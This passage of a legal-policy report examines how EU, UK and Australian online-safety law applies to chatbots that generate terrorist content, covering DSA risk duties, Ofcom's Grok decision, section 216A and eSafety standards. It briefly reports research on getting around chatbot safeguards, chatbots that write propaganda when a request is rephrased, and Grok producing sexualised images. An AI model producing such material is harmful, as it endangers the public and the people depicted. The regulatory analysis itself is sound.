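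Lorente and Gardhouse acknowledge that ChatGPT lacks the reposting and follower systems that spread material on social media. They consider its risk comparably serious because it can produce illegal material on demand, adapted to the user's aims and level of knowledge. They support this with research on ways around the safeguards, which shows that people can obtain illegal text but not how often they do or whether it leads to violence. A useful risk assessment would need evidence on both.

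Once OpenAI has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce that risk, such as changing the service's design, its moderation or how the company tests its algorithms. For terrorist content, OpenAI might retrain the model to refuse more requests, screen its replies, or keep extremist sites out of search results. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company already avoids linking to some sites with instructions for violence. The DSA does not prescribe a refusal rate or a list of forbidden answers, and Article 8 rules out a general obligation to monitor what users do.

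Independent auditors must check compliance every year under Article 37. Outside researchers can also apply for data on systemic risks, which could let them study how the model handles extremist requests. Natali Helberger, a professor of information law, told Jahangir that this right of access might extend to training data or model weights where researchers need them.

Article 36 adds an emergency power, and the recitals mention acts of terrorism as a possible cause of such an emergency. After an attack, the Commission could require OpenAI to examine whether ChatGPT was contributing significantly to the threat and to take measures against any such contribution for a limited period.

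Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and a poor risk assessment can be enough to incur one. PPC Land reports that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. A fine is a slow remedy, however, as that decision came almost two years after Temu's designation.

### Reporting an answer under Article 16

Article 16 comes closest to giving people a way to demand removal. A hosting service must let anyone report a specific item as illegal, decide on the report carefully and without undue delay, and tell that person what it decided. The article does not itself order the host to delete the item, but a sufficiently clear report gives the host knowledge of the content, and the host may then lose its liability exemption if it does nothing.

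Designation as a search engine does not by itself trigger the Article 16 duty to run a reporting system. If search engines are not hosts, nobody has a right under Article 16 to have OpenAI decide on a search answer. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosts, OpenAI must run a reporting system, but what people can report is still disputed. Article 16 refers to items "on their service", which could include generated output. But Article 17 requires a host to explain its decisions to the user who provided the information, and the liability exemption also concerns information from users, so together these provisions fit the user's prompt better than the chatbot's reply.

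In practice, OpenAI has not insisted on the distinction. It offers a reporting form under Article 16 and, according to its help page on reporting content, accepts complaints about individual responses as well as shared links and custom GPTs. A company can accept such reports without conceding that the law requires it to.

The form may not work well in practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested it with an account for a fictional 13-year-old in Dublin, and OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports (CCDH, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*). The sample was small, and the reports concerned material on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, some of which may have been lawful. The result is still a poor sign for anyone who reports a terrorist leaflet.

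Even a successful report may achieve little in a private chat. OpenAI lists enforcement measures such as closing an account, disabling sharing, blocking search results and restricting a custom GPT, but not deleting an answer from the conversation of the person who asked for it.

### Orders under Article 9

Article 9 of the EU's Digital Services Act, on orders to act against illegal content, applies to all intermediary services. Authorities can therefore send such an order to a search engine even if it is not a host.

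An authority's power to issue orders must come from other EU law or national law, however, because Article 9 does not create one. The DSA sets minimum conditions for these orders. An order must explain why the content is illegal and contain enough information for the company to find it, such as an exact web address. The company must then report whether and when it acted.

An order works well against a link in a chatbot's search results. If ChatGPT's search keeps sending people to an extremist site, an authority can identify the page and order OpenAI to block it, provided national law gives it that power. A leaflet that a chatbot writes in a private conversation has no public address, so the authority would first have to learn that it exists, perhaps from a seized phone. The provider could then find the conversation in its records, but the user might already have copied the text.

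Authorities do not appear to have used this route against OpenAI, which says it received no orders under Article 9 in 2024 or 2025. Officials may have had no suitable case, or they may not have regarded a chatbot as a place to send orders.

### The Commission's case on Grok

Grok's public replies are easier to classify because X is already a very large online platform. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been built into a social network, "as Grok is" (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

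The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems on 26 January 2026. Fears about child safety prompted it, but the legal route would be the same for terrorist content. X must assess and reduce risks from its service and related systems, so the Commission can examine what Grok posts without first deciding whether the author is the user, X or the company behind the model. Under the TCO Regulation, by contrast, X might argue that no user provided Grok's text.

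PPC Land's survey of enforcement shows no announced result in the case by the end of August 2026. It lists preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok but none on Grok. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. Verfassungsblog puts the usual length at 18 to 24 months, which would mean a decision between July 2027 and January 2028.

The €120 million fine against X in December 2025 came from a separate case about its advertising repository and other breaches. X has challenged that fine in the EU's General Court, according to MLex's *X challenges €120m Digital Services Act fine at EU court*.

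### The leaflet under the DSA

| Arrangement | Likely category | Can people report the leaflet under Article 16? | Does the duty to assess systemic risks cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot | Perhaps a host of prompts; a search engine only on the broadest reading | Doubtful | For ChatGPT's replies without search, disputed; for an undesignated app, no |
| Chatbot with web search | Search engine | Only if search engines are hosts and the duty includes generated output | For ChatGPT, probably, from January 2027 |
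| Chatbot with shared answers or user-made bots | Shared answer: host, possibly platform. Public bot: platform | Shared answer: yes. Bot: yes for its instructions, doubtful for each new leaflet | For ChatGPT, disputed; for an undesignated service, no |
| Bot that posts on a social platform | Platform | Yes, if the platform hosts the post | On X, yes |
| Downloadable model | None once it runs on the user's computer | No | No |

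Two similar leaflets could be treated differently depending on whether the chatbot searched the web. Suppose one user asks ChatGPT for a leaflet about a recent attack, and it looks up the details before writing. Another user asks for a leaflet about an older attack covered in the model's training data, so it doesn't search. The model writes the call to violence in both cases, but Recital 119 supports treating the whole of the first reply as a single search output. Barata's distinction would exclude both leaflets, while a broad view of "related systems" would bring both into OpenAI's risk assessment.

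Article 34 also places no duty on the provider of a chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if the chatbot refuses far fewer requests than ChatGPT does. If the provider lets users publish bots, it may have the ordinary duties of a host or platform, but these mostly concern complaints and particular items of content.

A site that distributes the weights of a downloadable model must handle reports about the files that users upload, and might have to decide whether a model trained to write propaganda is itself illegal. Removing the file would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

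## The view that new legislation is needed: the United Kingdom

The UK government thinks that closing the gap requires new legislation, not just a broader reading of existing law. The Online Safety Act places duties on particular kinds of service, which do not include standalone chatbots. Ofcom reached the same conclusion during the Grok scandal of early 2026, and Parliament has since given ministers the power to amend the Act for AI services.

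That power can determine which companies have duties. Whether a model's text counts as terrorist content is a separate problem, because the OSA defines such content through criminal offences, many of which depend on a person's intent.

### Which chatbots the Act covers

Ofcom explained how the Act applies to chatbots in *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It wrote the letter after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot, and after users of a chatbot site built imitations of dead British children. The letter describes three ways a service can come under the Act.

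A service is a user-to-user service if one user can come across content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared there. Ofcom counts chatbots whose answers people can share, group chats in which several people talk to the same bot, and sites where users publish bots for others to try as user-to-user services. Taylor Wessing points out that a service qualifies if other users could see the content, even if none do.

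Under British law, a search service is one that lets people search more than one website or database. This definition is broader than the DSA's, which requires a search of "in principle, all websites", so a chatbot that consults two medical databases could be a search service in Britain but not in the EU. The British duty to assess risks also has no threshold of 45 million users, so it applies to small providers too, as long as the service has "links with the United Kingdom" and no exemption applies.

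The third way is to publish or generate pornography. The main duty is then to check users' ages, which does not address terrorist content.

In December 2025, Ofcom said that the Act does not apply at all to a chatbot that only lets people talk to the bot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography. A standalone chatbot meets the first two conditions by definition. The pornography rules cover only images, video and audio, so a standalone chatbot that produces only text is always outside the Act.

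### The Grok decision

On 5 January 2026 Ofcom contacted X about reports that people were using the Grok account on X to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. It opened a formal investigation into X a week later. On 3 February, however, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which xAI provides. It could only consider whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography.

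The model could produce much the same image on X and in the separate Grok app. Other users could see the image on X, while in the app the person who asked for it received it in a one-to-one exchange, and Grok had not searched the internet to make it. Ofcom added that even when the Act covers a chatbot, it does not cover everything the chatbot generates. The duties on illegal content apply only to material that users share with each other or encounter in or via search results.

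This reasoning does not depend on the type of harm. If the standalone app had produced a terrorist leaflet, the leaflet would have been outside Ofcom's powers for the same reason, and Ofcom could not have used the rules on pornography instead.

The case against X is still open. Ofcom researchers used Ofcom-managed accounts to run a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, Ofcom dropped the parts of the case about protecting children, after X fixed a fault in its age checks, but kept the part about illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026)). Separately, in May, X made public commitments to Ofcom on how it handles illegal hate and terrorist content that people in the UK report. These commitments would presumably cover a terrorist post by Grok like any other post.

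### When content amounts to a terrorism offence

Section 59 of the OSA defines "terrorism content" as content that amounts to an offence listed in Schedule 5. The offences include inviting support for a banned organisation, encouraging terrorism and training for terrorism, as VOX-Pol's *The UK's Online Safety Act and 'Terrorist Content'* explains. Content can meet the definition even if nobody has been convicted and none of the conduct took place in the UK.

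Section 192 sets a lower test for moderators than a court would apply. A provider should treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. When a person has written the post, the moderator can consider the wording, the account and the surrounding discussion.

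A model has no intentions that a criminal court would recognise. For content from a bot or other automated tool, section 192(7) of the Act requires the provider to consider the conduct or mental state of the person "who may be assumed to control" the tool, or of the person who actually does, if the provider knows who that is. Taylor Wessing notes that under section 59(12) a bot's content can amount to an offence, but suggests, despite section 192(7), that the Act does not expressly deal with the mental element. The firm thinks intent would be easier to attribute with a simple rules-based bot than with an unpredictable AI system.

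The rule works well for a social media account that a propagandist has programmed to post slogans, because the propagandist controls the bot and the slogans reveal the purpose. It is much less clear who controls a general-purpose chatbot.

The company trains the model, writes its standing instructions and can switch it off, so it is more plausibly in control of the chatbot than the user is. But the company wants the chatbot to answer requests in general and has usually tried to block requests for leaflets that urge an attack. A moderator would therefore struggle to infer that the company meant to encourage terrorism, although some offences also cover recklessness, which matters for the company's own criminal liability. The user controls the chatbot only by giving it a task. If that counts as control, the user's intent is easy to infer from the request for such a leaflet.

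Even then, the private leaflet is not straightforward. The offence of encouraging terrorism, in section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006, concerns statements published to members of the public, and a user who keeps a text in a chat window has not published it. Section 2 is more likely to apply because it covers people who possess a terrorist publication with a view to distributing it. People usually want leaflets to hand them out, but a novelist or a trainer of content moderators might make the same request for another reason. Attack instructions are an easier case because possessing some kinds of information useful to terrorists can be an offence whether or not the person plans to pass it on.

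The EU's definition of terrorist content avoids part of this difficulty because an official can apply most of it without identifying anyone who controlled the model.

### Answers from the provider's own chatbot

The duties in the *Online Safety Act 2023* may not apply to some of a chatbot's answers, even on a service that the Act covers. For user-to-user services, section 59(14) limits "illegal content" to regulated user-generated content. Taylor Wessing concludes that posts from an account the provider controls do not count as such content, whether an employee or a chatbot writes them. The provider might have to mention the chatbot in its risk assessment but would have no duty to act on the chatbot's posts.

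There is a good argument that a public bot's reply is the content of the user who asked for it. Under section 55, user-generated content includes content that a user produces with software or an automated tool "applied by the user". Taylor Wessing itself reads this as a test of who applies the tool, not who controls it, so a business that hires another company's chatbot would still be the user responsible for the posts. By the same logic, someone who tags Grok on X and asks for a leaflet has applied a tool, and the reply is that person's content. Ofcom's case against X seems to need a similar reading, because it concerns images that people used Grok to create and share. No final decision has tested the argument, and it would not cover anything Grok posted without being asked.

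In its 2024 letter, Ofcom treats any text that a user-made bot creates as user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this, because the Act requires that another user may encounter the content through the service, and only one visitor sees a private exchange with a bot. Ofcom could reply that the bot's creator generated the text using the bot, and that the visitor is the other user who encounters it. This argument is reasonable when the creator instructed the bot to produce propaganda, but weaker when the creator published a harmless history tutor and a visitor prompted it to write a propaganda leaflet.

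The Act's rules for search services are not limited to user-generated content. The Act defines search results as content that the search engine presents in response to a user's search request, and Taylor Wessing notes that this is not limited to copies of other people's pages. A generated summary could therefore count as a search result. Rei-Anderson would include at most the material that the chatbot finds, and is unsure even about that, because the chatbot rather than the user may be doing the searching.

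Taylor Wessing also questions whether chatbots that send their queries to an outside search company have enough control over the search function to be search services. Ofcom suggests otherwise in its letter, which includes tools that modify or add to an existing search engine's results.

On any of these readings, a leaflet that ChatGPT writes without searching is hard to describe as a search result. If ChatGPT first looks up a recent attack and then writes a leaflet about it, Ofcom would have an arguable case that the leaflet is a search result.

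### Duties, codes and terrorism notices

A user-to-user service that the Act covers must take proportionate measures to keep people from encountering terrorism content. It must also reduce the risk that people use the service to commit priority offences, and quickly take down terrorism content it knows about. Illegal content under the Act includes material that would be illegal content if it were on the service, so the duty to prevent, unlike a removal order, can apply to a text that does not yet exist.

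Other parts of the duties suit chatbots less well. When assessing risk, a user-to-user service must consider how easily, quickly and widely people could disseminate content. It must also consider its algorithms, a word the Act uses 22 times, by Rei-Anderson's count, without defining it. Rei-Anderson thinks the word could include language models, but that the reference to dissemination suggests it means the systems that determine what a social network shows its users.

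Ofcom's codes of practice set out measures providers can take to comply. In its letter to AI companies, Ofcom recommended a named person responsible for compliance, a trained and well-resourced moderation team, swift takedown of illegal posts, and a simple way to complain. Taylor Wessing considers takedown and complaints systems poorly suited to chatbots and almost certainly insufficient. One existing terrorism-specific measure is to remove accounts run by banned organisations. A chatbot provider could do this, but it would not stop a sympathiser with no formal connection to a group.

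In June 2025 Ofcom consulted on further measures, including some to stop illegal content from going viral (*Statement* (2025)). It also proposed that certain services compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known terrorist material. Both ideas fit social networks better than chatbots, because a private answer cannot go viral until someone copies it elsewhere, and a newly written leaflet will not match the fingerprint of an old one. Fingerprints could still catch known propaganda that a user uploads to a chatbot for translation.

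Ofcom submitted draft changes to its illegal-content and child-protection codes to the government on 16 November 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026). The changes cannot take effect until they have gone before Parliament.

The Act has no equivalent of the EU's one-hour removal order. The closest power is in section 121, which lets Ofcom issue a notice requiring a service to use accredited technology to find and remove terrorism content, if Ofcom considers the notice necessary and proportionate. The notice covers a category of material, so Ofcom does not need the address of any particular item. This would be an advantage with a chatbot, which can produce a differently worded leaflet each time.

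For user-to-user services, however, the notice covers terrorism content only when people communicate it publicly. For child sexual abuse material, Parliament also allowed notices for private communications. A direct copy of the existing terrorism power would therefore not cover a leaflet that only one person has seen.

### What section 216A allows ministers to do

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, added section 216A to the OSA. This section lets the Secretary of State amend any provision of the OSA by regulations to reduce the risks to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

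An "AI service" is an internet service that can generate content with AI, even if only a small share of its content is AI-generated. This includes standalone chatbots and shopping sites that have a chatbot. Ministers may give providers of AI services the illegal-content duties that user-to-user and search services now have, or similar duties written for AI. They may also extend Ofcom's powers to demand information, impose fines, write codes and issue terrorism notices.

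Several details of the power bear directly on the leaflet:

- For AI-generated content, the definition of illegal content drops the restriction to user-generated material. This removes Taylor Wessing's objection about bots that the provider controls.
- Ministers may amend any provision of the OSA that mentions a bot or automated tool. They could therefore replace the rule about who controls a bot with one that fits a chatbot.
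- A duty about the *use* of a service for priority offences would not depend on whether the leaflet is illegal in itself. A provider might have to act when a user is plainly preparing propaganda for a banned group, even if no single reply amounts to an offence.
- Ministers may give Ofcom terrorism powers that are "similar" to the existing ones, which leaves room to drop the condition that content is public.

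The section also limits ministers' powers. They cannot change the OSA's definition of harm, and if they regulate foreign services, they must apply a UK-links test like the one for existing services. In the government's summary, a service has such a link if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that it presents a material risk of significant harm to them (*Delegated powers memorandum* (2026)).

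Ministers may also exempt types of AI service or set thresholds below which duties do not apply. The section lists no exempt services, but a retailer's bot that only answers delivery questions would be an obvious candidate for exemption. An exemption based on size would be harder to justify for terrorist content, since a small provider with weak safeguards may attract people whom larger providers refuse.

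### The objection to so wide a power

Lawyers call this a Henry VIII power because it lets ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. Both Houses must approve a draft of the regulations but cannot amend it. In *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026), Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University and adviser to the Online Safety Act Network, said the change amounted to "basically a third" of the OSA. Her comment covered both this power and a second one in a bill on children's wellbeing, and nobody can check the figure until the regulations exist.

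The government defends the power in its memorandum by saying that it could not put detailed duties in the bill before it had consulted and learned which measures work, and that it did not want to wait for another suitable bill. It also considers the power predictable because most of the duties must correspond or be similar to existing ones. This is true of the main duties, but the power to amend "any provision" goes further, and a future government could use it differently.

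Some experts Yan interviewed did not see a sharp break with the past. Elena Abrusci of Brunel University noted that ministers could already add offences to the OSA by regulations. Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, accepted the need for speed and pointed out that the powers "aren't necessarily a blank cheque", because they concern specific harms. Owen Bennett, who used to run Ofcom's international work on online safety, worried more about trust, because the OSA's legitimacy rests partly on the long public argument that produced it.

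Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK predicted that haste would leave loopholes for companies to exploit. This is worth taking seriously because a court can quash regulations that go beyond the power Parliament gave, but it cannot quash an Act. A provider facing a large fine could therefore also challenge the regulations themselves.

Woods also objected that the power is too narrow in one respect. To fit into a crime bill, it had to concern illegal content and offences, but many problems with chatbots involve mental health and dependence. This gap also matters for terrorism, because new duties about illegal content might not cover a chatbot that feeds a user's grievances without writing anything that amounts to an offence.

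### The December 2026 consultation

In February 2026 the UK government promised to "force all AI chatbot providers to abide by illegal content duties". Its consultation opened on 8 December and closes on 26 January 2027. Ministers have already decided to act and are asking only about the method, as Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). They propose a new category of AI services, supervised by Ofcom, to address harms including terrorist content.

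The UK government is asking which services to cover and what to require of them. Its proposals extend beyond chatbots to generators of images, video and audio, and to tools that act on a user's behalf. *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (The News International, 2026) reports that the proposals also cover code generators and mentions targeted exemptions. Because of these exemptions, the law may cover most services rather than "all" of them, as stated in February.

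Each provider in the new category would have to assess how likely its service is to generate illegal material and reduce that risk. Ofcom could fine a provider that failed to do so up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. As with other systemic duties, a single generated leaflet would not by itself prove a breach.

The government plans to lay regulations before Parliament in 2027. The Crime and Policing Act requires it to report on its progress by 31 December 2026 unless it has laid draft regulations by then, which is very unlikely because the consultation is still open. New duties may not take effect as soon as Parliament approves the regulations. The OSA's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, 17 months after Parliament passed it, once Ofcom had written the codes. Ofcom can now build on those codes, but it would need to adapt them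 to services that generate the content themselves.

### The offence that the Lords wanted

The House of Lords had favoured a harsher approach. On 18 March 2026 it voted to criminalise developing or supplying a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes. For adult users, the offence would have covered content that promotes terrorism, violence, or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it would also have covered material harmful to children, such as encouragement of self-harm. Companies would have had to assess and address risks before releasing a chatbot in the UK, and the maximum penalty would have been five years in prison.

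The government preferred regulation under the OSA, and law firms have since given conflicting accounts of what happened to the offence. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* lists it as part of the new Act. On 11 June, six weeks after the bill became law, RPC still described it as a proposal on its way to the House of Commons. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) does not list it among the Act's new offences and concludes that the Act "only lays the groundwork" for regulating AI services.

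The enacted text supports Osborne Clarke. Wiggin places the offence of supplying a chatbot next to the power to amend the OSA and a new rule on companies' liability for crimes by senior managers. In the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, those provisions are sections 248 and 250. Section 249 contains only the duty to report on progress, and the surrounding provisions contain no such offence. Wiggin may have relied on a version of the bill that still included the Lords' amendments.

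The Act does create offences for some AI tools. Osborne Clarke lists new crimes of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or non-consensual intimate images. These offences concern tools made or adapted for an illegal purpose. The Lords' offence would also have applied to general-purpose chatbots, so a company could have faced prosecution over a product that millions of people use lawfully.

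### The leaflet before and after the change

The table assumes that the leaflet amounts to an offence and that ministers use section 216A broadly.

| Arrangement | Do the OSA's illegal-content duties cover the leaflet now? | After the planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone chatbot | No | Yes, unless ministers exempt the service |
| Chatbot with web search | Without a search, no. After a search, disputed | Yes |
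| Chatbot with shared answers or user-made bots | Shared answer: yes. Bot's reply to one visitor: yes according to Ofcom, doubtful according to Rei-Anderson | Yes |
| Bot that posts on a social platform | Yes if a user runs the bot, probably if a user asked for the post, otherwise doubtful | Yes |
| Downloadable model | No | Probably not |

The first assumption is the weaker one for a private leaflet. If ministers extend the duties but leave section 192(7) unchanged, a provider could argue that the leaflet is not illegal content because the provider controls the chatbot and did not intend to encourage terrorism. This defence would be odd, since the provider would be citing its own control of the system to avoid a duty. Ministers could prevent it by making the user's apparent purpose decisive, or by relying mainly on the duty about the use of AI services for priority offences.

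A model on someone's own computer would probably not be covered because it is not an internet service. But a site that distributes model weights may already be a user-to-user service if users upload models for others to download, and it would also be an AI service if visitors can run the models on its servers. Rei-Anderson asks whether a site such as Hugging Face could realistically assess every model it hosts for possible illegal output. Exempting such sites would spare them that work, but the exemption would also cover models trained specifically to write propaganda.

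## Rules written for generative AI: Australia

Australia has had binding duties for services that generate material since 22 December 2024, while Britain is still consulting on its own duties. The eSafety Commissioner's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) sets out these duties and aims in part to manage the risk that Australians will "solicit, generate, distribute, get access to or be exposed to" certain illegal material. Because the standard covers generating as well as distributing, a provider can't avoid the duties by arguing that no user supplied the material or that only one person saw it.

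The eSafety Commissioner's *Industry standards to tackle worst-of-the-worst online content a key step closer* (2024) describes designated internet services as a broad category that includes apps, websites, file storage and some AI services. Foreign companies must comply to the extent that they serve people in Australia. If a service's main purpose better fits another industry code or standard, that code or standard applies instead. Social networks and search engines, for example, have their own codes.

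### Which AI services count as high impact

A service is a "high impact generative AI" service if it uses machine learning models to let people produce material and someone could use it to generate "synthetic high impact material". A text such as a leaflet counts as high impact material if it would fall into one of the two strictest categories for publications in Australia's classification scheme, Category 2 Restricted or Refused Classification. A leaflet that urges an attack would very probably be refused classification.

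Almost any capable model could produce such a text without safeguards, so classification depends mainly on the exception, under which a service is not high impact if its controls make the risk of generating such material "immaterial". The eSafety Commissioner gives pornography generators, and apps that "nudify" images without effective controls to protect children, as possible examples of high impact services. The provider of a mainstream chatbot that refuses nearly all requests for propaganda could argue that the chatbot is outside the category.

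The standard sets no failure rate above which a risk is no longer immaterial, and the provider makes the first judgment. One leaflet after thousands of refusals might be consistent with an immaterial risk. A chatbot that writes the leaflet whenever the user rephrases the request is plainly high impact. A provider would need test results, perhaps graded by severity, to defend a judgment between these extremes.

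Before launch, a provider outside the category must usually still make a written assessment of the risk that people will use its service to generate or find the illegal material that the standard covers. The assessment must consider any generative AI features and the controls on them. High-risk services fall in Tier 1, moderate-risk services in Tier 2 and low-risk services in Tier 3. Tier 3 providers have few duties beyond giving the regulator documents on request and telling it about new features that significantly raise the risk. If a chatbot writes the leaflet, a Tier 2 provider must remove the text, but the standard doesn't require a Tier 3 provider to do so or to close the user's account.

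Companies that supply a trained model for other businesses to build into their own products generally start in Tier 3. The heavier duties fall on the business that offers the chatbot to the public, which may know much less about the model. According to a note in the standard, a provider that lacks visibility of, or control over, its model has to rely on whatever other measures are available.

### The classes of illegal material

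Class 1 material is broadly material that has been, or would be, refused classification under the classification scheme. The standard divides part of it into class 1A, which covers child sexual exploitation material, pro-terror material, and extreme crime and violence, and class 1B, which covers other crime and violence, and drug-related material. Separate codes for classes 1C and 2 mainly keep children away from pornography and other high-impact material, including simulated gambling, according to Mondaq's *New online safety codes require age verification for explicit content*.

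A high impact generative AI service has different duties for each kind of material:

| Duty | Pro-terror material | Extreme crime and violence | Class 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond appropriately when a user breaks the terms of use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the material as soon as practicable | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Notify police or outside experts in some cases | Yes | No | No |
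| Prevent the model from generating it, and test for this | Yes | No | No |

Pro-terror material therefore has much the same status as child sexual exploitation material and carries heavier duties than the rest of its own class.

This severity scale has legal consequences, but it is coarse. Crime and violence material becomes "extreme" if its impact is greater, for example because it is more detailed, realistic or interactive. Pro-terror material has no such levels. A slogan that urges an attack and a workable set of instructions have the same classification and bring the same duties, although the instructions could be far more dangerous. Anyone grading a model's terrorist output by severity would have to devise finer levels.

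The definition of pro-terror material covers class 1 material that directly or indirectly encourages a terrorist act or gives instruction on committing one. It also covers direct praise of such an act if there is a substantial risk that the praise might lead someone to commit one. The definition does not depend on the author's intent, so a moderator can apply it to a model's text without asking who controlled the model, a question that the UK's Online Safety Act requires moderators to ask.

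The eSafety Commissioner exempts material whose availability on a service can fairly be seen as a contribution to public debate, or as satire or entertainment. This exemption fits a parody that a user shares. It is harder to apply when a novelist generates a terrorist leaflet for a thriller in a private chat, because the purpose is entertainment but the text is available to nobody else.

### What a high impact service must do

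The most demanding duty is in section 22. The provider must have systems that "prevent" people from using its generative features to produce pro-terror material. It must also regularly review and test its models for this risk, promptly adjust them in response to the results, and have a way, such as a marker of origin, to distinguish the models' output from other material.

That paragraph does not expressly limit "prevent" to what is reasonable. On a literal reading, a single leaflet would show that the systems had failed. A provider would reply that the duty is to implement systems, that no system stops everything, and that the same section requires "regular" testing because the drafters expected failures. The provider's reading seems better, but the wording allows the regulator to argue otherwise.

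If the provider learns that someone has generated pro-terror material, it must remove the material as soon as practicable, unless police need it kept. It must also ensure that the service no longer permits "access to or distribution or generation of the material". Preventing generation is difficult because a model can word each leaflet differently. The provider must also close the accounts of users who repeatedly break the ban and prevent them from opening new ones.

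The provider must report material to the police if it believes the material is evidence of a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety in Australia. Other newly discovered pro-terror material goes to an organisation with counter-terrorism expertise. Fingerprinting cannot catch new leaflets, and this referral partly makes up for that. Once experts have verified a leaflet, it becomes "known" material, and services must try to detect copies of it, possibly including copies that users paste into a chatbot.

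A service with at least a million monthly users in Australia must also invest each year in better safety technology.

### Sites that distribute models

A *model distribution platform*, such as Hugging Face, is a service that lets users upload machine learning models and has making models available as one of its purposes. Even if the platform also lets visitors run the models on its servers, it does not count as a high impact generative AI service, so the duties to prevent and test for pro-terror output do not apply to it.

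The platform's main duty is to set and enforce certain terms in its contract with users. Those terms must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that someone will use an uploaded model to generate pro-terror material, and must let the platform delete or restrict a model that someone has used this way. If the platform learns of a breach, it must enforce the terms, and in court it would have to produce evidence of what it did.

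Material that people generate elsewhere with a downloaded model is generally not part of the platform's service. However, the platform must let people complain to it about what its models generate. Once it knows that someone has used a model to produce pro-terror material, it must also take appropriate action, which may mean limiting access to the model.

Rei-Anderson asked whether such a site could realistically assess every model it hosts under the UK's rules. Australia's rules don't require it to, because the uploader takes the first precautions and the platform responds to what it learns. This approach is weak in that the platform may learn very little, since a person who generates a leaflet at home is unlikely to report it.

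### Penalties and early enforcement

Companies that break the standard can be fined under the Online Safety Act 2021, and in 2025 the regulator put the maximum at A$49.5 million. In November of that year, it announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about Australians misusing models from the site. The new terms require account holders to reduce the risk of misuse of the models they upload, including for pro-terror material. This contractual change may not have made propaganda harder to generate.

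### What Google disclosed about Gemini

In March 2024 the regulator also used a separate power to demand information, sending legal notices that required Google, Meta, X, WhatsApp, Telegram and Reddit to report on their steps against terrorist and violent extremist material (Capital Brief's *Tech giants to report on how they tackle terrorism to eSafety Commissioner* lists the six). The companies' answers were mostly about ordinary hosting and messaging. WhatsApp took a day on average to respond to user reports of such material and Threads took 2.5 days, according to the regulator's release on Medianet (2025).

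Google's answer also covered its chatbot, Gemini. Reuters reported in March 2025 that Google had received 258 user reports worldwide, over about 11 months to February 2024, of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist material made with Gemini. Google had received another 86 reports about suspected child exploitation material. It used fingerprints of known material to find child abuse images made with Gemini, but did not do the same for terrorist material.

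Google did not say how many of the 258 reports it had verified, so they show only that some users thought Gemini had produced terrorist material. They don't show how serious the material was, whether it came from Australia, or whether anybody used it. The true number of cases could also be much higher, because someone who asks for terrorist material and gets it has no reason to report it. The reports probably came from people who saw the material after somebody shared it, or from users who were shocked by an answer. The figures also predate both the standard and several generations of Gemini.

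In February 2025, the regulator fined Telegram A$957,780 for answering its notice about five months late. The fine had nothing to do with generated output.

### The Digital Duty of Care

On 25 November 2026 Australia's Parliament passed a much broader law, the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill. The House of Representatives had approved an earlier version in October, and the government made a deal with the Greens to get it through the Senate. *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the law covers AI chatbots. The Greens' amendments raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of a company's global revenue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the deal is also meant to let people sue over harm from the design or operation of social media platforms.

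The September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), would require a person responsible for an online service to ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable", although Parliament has since amended the draft. What is reasonably practicable depends on the likelihood and degree of harm, what the person knows or should know, and the available remedies, including their cost and their effect on privacy.

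Under the draft, seriously harmful material includes anything that supports a listed terrorist organisation or that encourages or praises a terrorist act. This is wider than the current definition of pro-terror material, because praise counts even if it does not create a substantial risk that someone will act on it. The draft excludes lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults", but this would not cover a private conversation with a chatbot, because a chatbot is not an adult.

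Providers would have to assess the likelihood and severity of foreseeable risks every year, and before any change that could create new risks. The regulator could set "standards, benchmarks or other metrics" for those assessments. It could also use false identities to test services and generate material with AI, as long as producing or possessing the material was not an offence. That condition could rule out the most useful test, which is whether a chatbot will write attack instructions.

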